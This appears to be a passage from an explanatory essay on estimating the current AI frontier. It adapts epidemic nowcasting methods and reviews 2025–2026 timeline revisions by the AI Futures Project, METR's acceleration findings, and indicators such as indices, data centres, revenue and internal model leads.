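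The correction is accurate only if the estimate of F(d) is accurate. If overloaded laboratories have reported 30% of Friday's cases instead of the usual 40%, the true total is 1,000 and the nowcast of 750 is a quarter too low. Growth can also distort the estimate of F(d). If half of all cases take one day to report and half take ten, and new cases double every three days, today's quick reports come from yesterday's cases, while today's slow reports come from a day with only an eighth as many new cases. Eight out of nine reports arriving today will therefore have taken one day, and someone who estimated delays from them would think that 89% of cases are reported within a day, when the true share is 50%.

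Health agencies had to do this under pressure during the COVID-19 pandemic. Daniel Wolffram and colleagues compared eight nowcasting methods in Germany in real time, from 22 November 2021 to 29 April 2022. Every day, research teams estimated the seven-day number of COVID-19 hospitalizations per 100,000 inhabitants for that day and each of the previous 28. Hospitalizations were counted by the date of the positive test, and people often enter hospital well after testing positive, so the figures could take weeks or months to become complete. The methods removed much of the resulting error. But most teams underestimated very long delays, so their nowcasts were slightly too low, and almost all gave uncertainty ranges that were too narrow.

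A nowcast by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) did much worse when the Omicron variant appeared. Laboratories needed weeks to sequence samples of the virus, so the CDC used a model to project each variant's share of current infections. On 20 December 2021 it estimated that Omicron had caused 73.2% of new US cases in the week ending 18 December, with a 95% interval of 34.0% to 94.9%. Eight days later, with more samples from that week, it lowered the estimate to 22.5%, below the original interval. The CDC was right that Omicron would soon dominate, but its model projected the takeover too early. Nowcasts are least reliable when a new variant is spreading, which is also when officials most want to know the current figure.

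The general approach is useful for AI because outsiders can treat the newest information as incomplete, estimate what has yet to arrive, and state how unsure they are. The distortion from growth also has a counterpart in AI, since the known release delays leave out models that companies are still holding back.

The formula works badly with so few models. If we ignore uncertainty about F(d), a nowcast based on 300 reports, when 40% are expected to have arrived, has a 95% range of roughly 685 to 815. Suppose instead that 40% of new frontier models become public within two months, and an outsider has seen two. The formula gives a total of five. But if only two exist, there is a 16% chance that both are already public, and if ten exist, there is a 17% chance that no more than two are, so the outsider can't rule out any total from two to ten.

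AI also has no stable F(d) to estimate. OpenAI's delay appears to have varied by months from one model to another, and companies can change it whenever they like, for example to protect a trade secret. Dividing by F(d) assumes that every case will eventually appear in the data, which is false for a model such as GPT-6.1 Astra if OpenAI never releases it. A nowcast of reported cases similarly leaves out infected people who never take a test. Epidemiologists can estimate the size of that group by testing a random sample of the population, but outsiders can't randomly sample the models inside AI companies.

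## How forecasters keep their estimates current

The delay in reporting AI progress isn't stable enough for forecasters to correct for, so they have to combine several incomplete indicators to estimate where the frontier is now, and revise the estimate as evidence arrives. The AI Futures Project publishes its revisions with the reasons for them, so outsiders can see which evidence changed its forecast dates and by how much.

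### From AI 2027 to April 2026

When Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published their scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, they thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI. Their median dates were later, as they explained in a note added that November. The most likely year and the median can easily differ. Someone who gives 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028 and 10% each to 2029 and 2030 has 2027 as the most likely year but 2030 as the median.

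The note appeared in the same month that Kokotajlo's later dates made news. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Marcus cited those dates to argue that AGI would not arrive during President Trump's second term. He also reported that a White House adviser was annoyed at having believed the scenario. Marcus may be right about the date, but a median after January 2029 still leaves a substantial chance that AGI arrives earlier, so the revision could not justify ruling that out.

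In December 2025 the group released a new forecasting model. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), it put full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous model had, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. METR's findings at Anthropic later cast doubt on this assumption.

The AI Futures Project was mainly forecasting the arrival of an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates earlier again, shifting Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

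Part of the change came from new measurements. The group adopted METR's larger set of tasks and added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of how long the time horizon takes to double from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland lowered his from 5.5 to 4.5.

Kokotajlo also reduced his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one year, because Opus 4.6 impressed him. If the horizon doubles every four months, the lower requirement brings the date forward by log₂(3), or about 1.6, doublings, which is about six months. On this simple calculation, roughly a third of his 18-month revision came from his impression of one model.

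### Time horizons, coding speed-up and revenue

Nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, and the group doubted that any finite number was right. In August it therefore added two more ways to estimate how capable such an AI must be, one based on revenue and the other on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies.

The simplest version of the uplift method assumes that the amount above 1 grows exponentially. If U₀ is today's uplift, U* the uplift of an Automated Coder and d the doubling time, the wait is

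t = d × log₂((U* − 1) / (U₀ − 1))

In August, the AI Futures Project published Kokotajlo's central guesses: a present uplift of 2, a target of 20 and a doubling time of 5 months. With these values, reaching the target takes 5 × log₂(19), or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, the date would be November 2027.

The doubling time is the hardest of these numbers to defend. Surveys of Anthropic's staff put uplift at 1.25 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and at 4 with Mythos Preview seven months later, so the excess over 1 doubled every two months. The group lengthened this to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt. The first survey figure is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding agent, while the second is a geometric mean. The doubling time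 is still correct if staff always exaggerate the excess by the same proportion, but it is too short if they exaggerate more with each new model.

For the revenue method, the group fitted a curve to past data, in which the leading AI developer's annualised revenue rose tenfold for every 15 ECI points. It then guessed how much revenue a company would have when it first built an Automated Coder. Each author weighted the three methods and combined them, with the most weight on uplift.

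The three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people chose the inputs and all three methods use the same model of future progress. The group said that it might have been unconsciously biased towards its existing views, and that Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before setting his uplift figures.

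### The revision after METR's report

On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings on Anthropic, the group revised its dates sharply. It now focused on a Superhuman AI Researcher, the point at which a company would rather rely only on AI systems for research than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. This milestone is harder to reach than an Automated Coder, so the upper and lower halves of the table are not directly comparable.

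| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| Before November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | About the end of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from METR's central figures that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. In August, even the group's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. The group had also judged in August that events were moving at 70–90% of the speed of the AI 2027 scenario, but in November it estimated that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of that scenario.

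Its new date comes from several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Run the group's model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extend recent growth in research taste (judgement about which research is worth doing) | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the rise in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
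| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The earliest date is the least convincing. It comes from keeping only the runs that match METR's figure, which was very unlikely under the August forecasts. It therefore relies on a small, unusual part of a model that had just failed. The date moved later when the runs also had to show a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026.

All the dates are sensitive to METR's estimate of how much Anthropic's pace increased. If the pace was m times the earlier one and AI caused 80% of the increase, the speed-up from AI is m / (1 + 0.2 × (m − 1)). METR's central value of 2 gives a speed-up of 1.7, while the low end of its range, 1.3, gives 1.2 and the high end, 3, gives 2.1. Greenblatt had already expected a speed-up of 1.2 for 2026, so that result would hardly have justified a revision.

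Other people revised their views too. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, saw a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or a government would be overthrown. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls this timescale an outlier even among people who worry about AI. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He agreed with the direction of the revisions but thought some people were overreacting. Ramez Naam argued that month for a revision in the opposite direction, based on OpenAI's and Google's data about real work.

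Many of the people who revised their estimates were responding to the same report, which had most of its evidence removed, so their agreement adds little evidence beyond the report itself. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who was among those alarmed, said the debate most urgently needed more and better concrete evidence.

### Indices, system cards, leaks and surveys

Composite indices such as the ECI can include a public model soon after its release, but each new edition may change the old scores, as happened with o3. A forecaster should therefore calculate a trend from a single edition and recalculate it when a new one appears.

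Converting scores between indices causes further errors. In the spring, Todd contrasted two results for Mythos Preview. An outside estimate put the model on the trend of Epoch AI's index, the ECI, while Anthropic's own index showed about six months of progress in two months. A reader pointed out that both results came from the same Anthropic data, which someone had converted to the ECI's scale to produce the outside estimate. The converted score was probably also slightly too high, because Anthropic and Epoch AI had apparently fixed their scales to different versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

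System cards contain information that outsiders cannot collect themselves, such as the results of staff surveys, but companies usually publish them when they release a model. By then, employees may have been using the model for weeks. Even so, the Haiku 5.5 card gave a useful early signal of the acceleration that METR later found.

Leaks can arrive earlier but are harder to interpret, as were those about OpenAI's Orion. In August 2026, Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project mentioned a more helpful rumour, that companies might have a backlog of pretraining improvements that could lift progress above its trend that year. OpenAI's loss figures in November fitted this. The group's model had accounted for the rumour only roughly, and its input data were eight months old.

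Frequent surveys show how experts' views change, but their answers are only as current as what they have read. AI forecasters could make it cheap to ask again after news such as METR's result for Mythos Preview, which exceeded the starting figure in LEAP's spring survey. A team of human superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. However, in a test about a year earlier, AIs did significantly worse on questions that depended on another event happening first. Questions about what a company will do if a rival releases a stronger model are of this kind.

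### Data centres, revenue and staff

A company has to build a data centre before it can train a model there, so construction can give outsiders a year or more of warning. Epoch AI estimates the power of large sites from satellite images of features such as cooling equipment, and compares the results with permits and company statements. Permits alone can mislead. In early 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI applied for permits for 15 gas turbines at its site in Memphis, but an environmental group published aerial photographs showing 35.

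Power is only the first step towards an estimate of a training run:

operations = (site power / power per chip) × speed per chip × share of speed achieved × time × share of the site used

Suppose a site draws 100 megawatts and each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling. The site can then power about 71,000 chips. If each can do 10^15 operations a second and achieves 35% of that for 90 days, the whole site performs about 1.9 × 10^26 operations, nearly twice the threshold in California's SB 53. But outsiders can't tell from a satellite image how much of the site the company uses for the training run. If it uses only a quarter, and the rest for experiments and customers, the run is less than half the threshold.

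METR found that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic, so even perfect knowledge of computing power would not have revealed it.

The market price of computing power changes daily and responds to demand as well as supply. Todd notes that the price of renting AI chips had historically fallen by about 30% a year but rose by 30% in four months in early 2026. He would expect such a rise if AI's value were growing faster than companies could add chips, but a temporary rush for coding agents would have the same effect.

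Revenue is hard to fake for long, and businesses pay more for AI that does more. Inverting the AI Futures Project's historical relationship gives

gain in ECI points = 15 × log₁₀(new revenue / old revenue)

Anthropic's revenue tripled in the first three months of 2026, an annualised growth rate of 81-fold. The formula converts this to 7 points in a quarter, or 29 a year. METR's later findings imply about 26 a year on Anthropic's own index, so revenue seems to have given an early signal of the acceleration. But this may be a coincidence. Some of the growth came from winning a larger share of the market, and revenue does not reflect the capability of models that are not on sale, which then included Mythos Preview.

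Job advertisements and headcounts are easy to observe but only loosely connected to progress. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a hiring spree might have helped start the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. Headcount also becomes a worse guide as AI does more of the research.

Statements by staff are a better source, though rarely precise. Tao Lin, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, expects broadly superhuman AI by about the end of 2027. According to the Free Press Journal's *All Humans Will Be Permanently Unemployable*, this is his own forecast and not the company's. The AI Futures Project sensibly gives such predictions a little weight. If nobody at the companies expected an Automated Coder by 2029, that would be good evidence against one arriving by then, so the fact that some people do expect it must be some evidence in favour.

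Forecasters can also adjust for a source's past errors. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with events and found that company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. A forecaster who assumed that whatever they promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have done well. The missed predictions for 2025 suggest that leaders were more over-optimistic than this, and the right adjustment probably depends on the type of claim.

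### An illustrative estimate of the internal frontier

With a public score P, a pace of g points a year and an internal lead of L months, a simple estimate of the best internal model is

I = P + g × L/12

The illustrative figures below use the AI Futures Project's August 2026 estimates of the current ECI (161) and its growth (15 points a year). The last column doubles that growth rate, as if METR's finding about Anthropic applied to the whole frontier.

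| Assumed lead | 15 points a year | 30 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 164.8 | 168.5 |
| 6 months | 168.5 | 176.0 |
| 9 months | 172.3 | 183.5 |

At the ordinary pace, the estimates span 7.5 points. Doubling the pace doubles the span to 15, and someone unsure about both the lead and the pace has to allow for a span of nearly 19.

The length of the lead matters most here, because it varies threefold while the pace varies only twofold. With a three-month lead, doubling the pace adds less than 4 points, which is smaller than the uncertainty in a typical score. Epoch AI's interval for GPT-5.5, for example, is 11 points wide. With a nine-month lead, doubling the pace adds more than 11 points.

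A three-month delay between training and release is easier to support than a nine-month one. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training one of its unreleased models in July, so by early November the model had gone unreleased for at least three months. GPT-4 was released seven months after its training ended. Anthropic's own scores in December showed a gap of 6.9 points between its best internal and public models, close to the table's 7.5 points for three months at the doubled pace. The match is only rough because Anthropic uses a different index.

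The table also assumes that the faster pace lasted for the whole lead. If the lead is nine months but the pace doubled only in the last three, the estimate is 176 instead of 183.5. OpenAI and Google have since released more models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini Neon, which Zvi mentions in *AI #196*. An estimate for December would therefore have to start from a newer public score, but the number of points to add would stay the same. Outsiders could narrow the range most by learning when each company finished training its best internal model.

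### How far and how often to revise

One surprising model should usually change a forecast only a little. Suppose a forecaster thinks the frontier gains 15 points a year, give or take 3 (one standard deviation), and a new release suggests 30, give or take 10. Weighting each figure by the inverse of its squared uncertainty gives a new estimate of 16.2. If three releases in a row suggest 30, the estimate rises to 18.2. This assumes the three are independent. If they all did well because of the same flaw in a benchmark, they should move the estimate little more than one release would.

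After GPT-5 came out, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research projected AI progress by assuming that the length of tasks AI can complete would double every 170 days. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he estimated that AI was about four years from completing month-long tasks with 80% reliability, and he became more sceptical of very short timelines. Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 then exceeded his expectations, though he did not consider this a large update by itself. After Opus 4.6 exceeded them again, he moved towards faster progress in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. He put the doubling time during 2025 at about 3.5 months for tasks that AI completes half the time. At that rate, the four-year estimate would fall to two and a half years.

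Forecasters can check whether they overreact before they know the outcome. If a forecaster's probabilities are well calibrated and start at p, the squared changes up to the outcome should add up to p × (1 − p) on average over many questions. For a question that starts at 50%, that is 0.25. A forecaster who drops to 20% after one release, returns to 50% after the next and drops to 20% again has already reached 3 × 0.3², or 0.27. That can happen on one question, but a forecaster who regularly exceeds the expected total is reacting to noise.

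Repeated revisions in the same direction can indicate that a forecaster is updating too slowly. The AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier in April, August and November. If earlier and later revisions were equally likely each time, all three would go in the same direction a quarter of the time, so this is only weak evidence that the group had been too slow.

The best evidence on how often to revise comes from outside AI. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues found in *Small Steps to Accuracy* (2020) that the more accurate forecasters in a geopolitical tournament tended to revise often and in small steps. Frequent revision may not have made them accurate, since people who follow the news closely would both revise more often and forecast better. Evidence about AI also arrives less gradually, and a report like METR's can justify a large revision.

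Lifland and colleagues wrote their November post quickly because they considered it urgent, and they warned that it might contain modelling errors. Forecasters also sometimes revise their estimates without new evidence. A commenter on *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026) first placed his views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then looked at his own numbers and found that he was close to Lifland. He said that his views were not very stable on reflection.

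### What to write down

Forecasters need to date their inputs as well as their conclusions, because an August forecast that uses data from the previous December is partly eight months old. They should also record which model produced each score and with what settings, so that nobody later mistakes an improvement in the harness for an improvement in the model.

Forecasters need separate estimates for the most advanced public AI models and the most advanced models inside companies. Until August, the AI Futures Project compared a single estimate of AI's effect on research with both the public and the internal figures in AI 2027. With only one estimate, forecasters cannot tell whether a surprise came from faster progress or from a company releasing a model sooner.

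Forecasters who write down in advance what would change their minds find it harder to explain away unwelcome results. In the spring, Todd listed five things that would help show whether AI was accelerating, including whether Mythos Preview would reach an 80% time horizon of about 6 hours. METR's figure in May was 3.1 hours, yet in November METR concluded that Anthropic had been accelerating since late 2025. Todd was right to list several indicators, because this one alone would have wrongly suggested that AI was not accelerating. It also helps to note how much weight each result should get, given how noisy it is.

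Forecasters can also evaluate a company's prediction by working out what would have to happen before it came true. Redwood Research did this for Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027, which gave outsiders milestones to check regardless of the company's motives.

Scoring old forecasts shows forecasters which way they tend to err, but they can draw the wrong lesson from a single result. For AI 2027, the group's model predicted a superhuman coder by December 2028, and Lifland chose 2030 to allow for unknown errors. By August 2026 he thought the 2030 date looked better, so he again set his forecast later than the model's, but by a smaller margin. Three months after that, he moved it much earlier.

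Forecasters should also keep separate scores for each subject. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, found that most of the technical predictions in Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* had held up, but most of the political and cultural ones had not. A good record on benchmarks is therefore little reason to trust the same person on whether a government will intervene or a company will hold back its next model.
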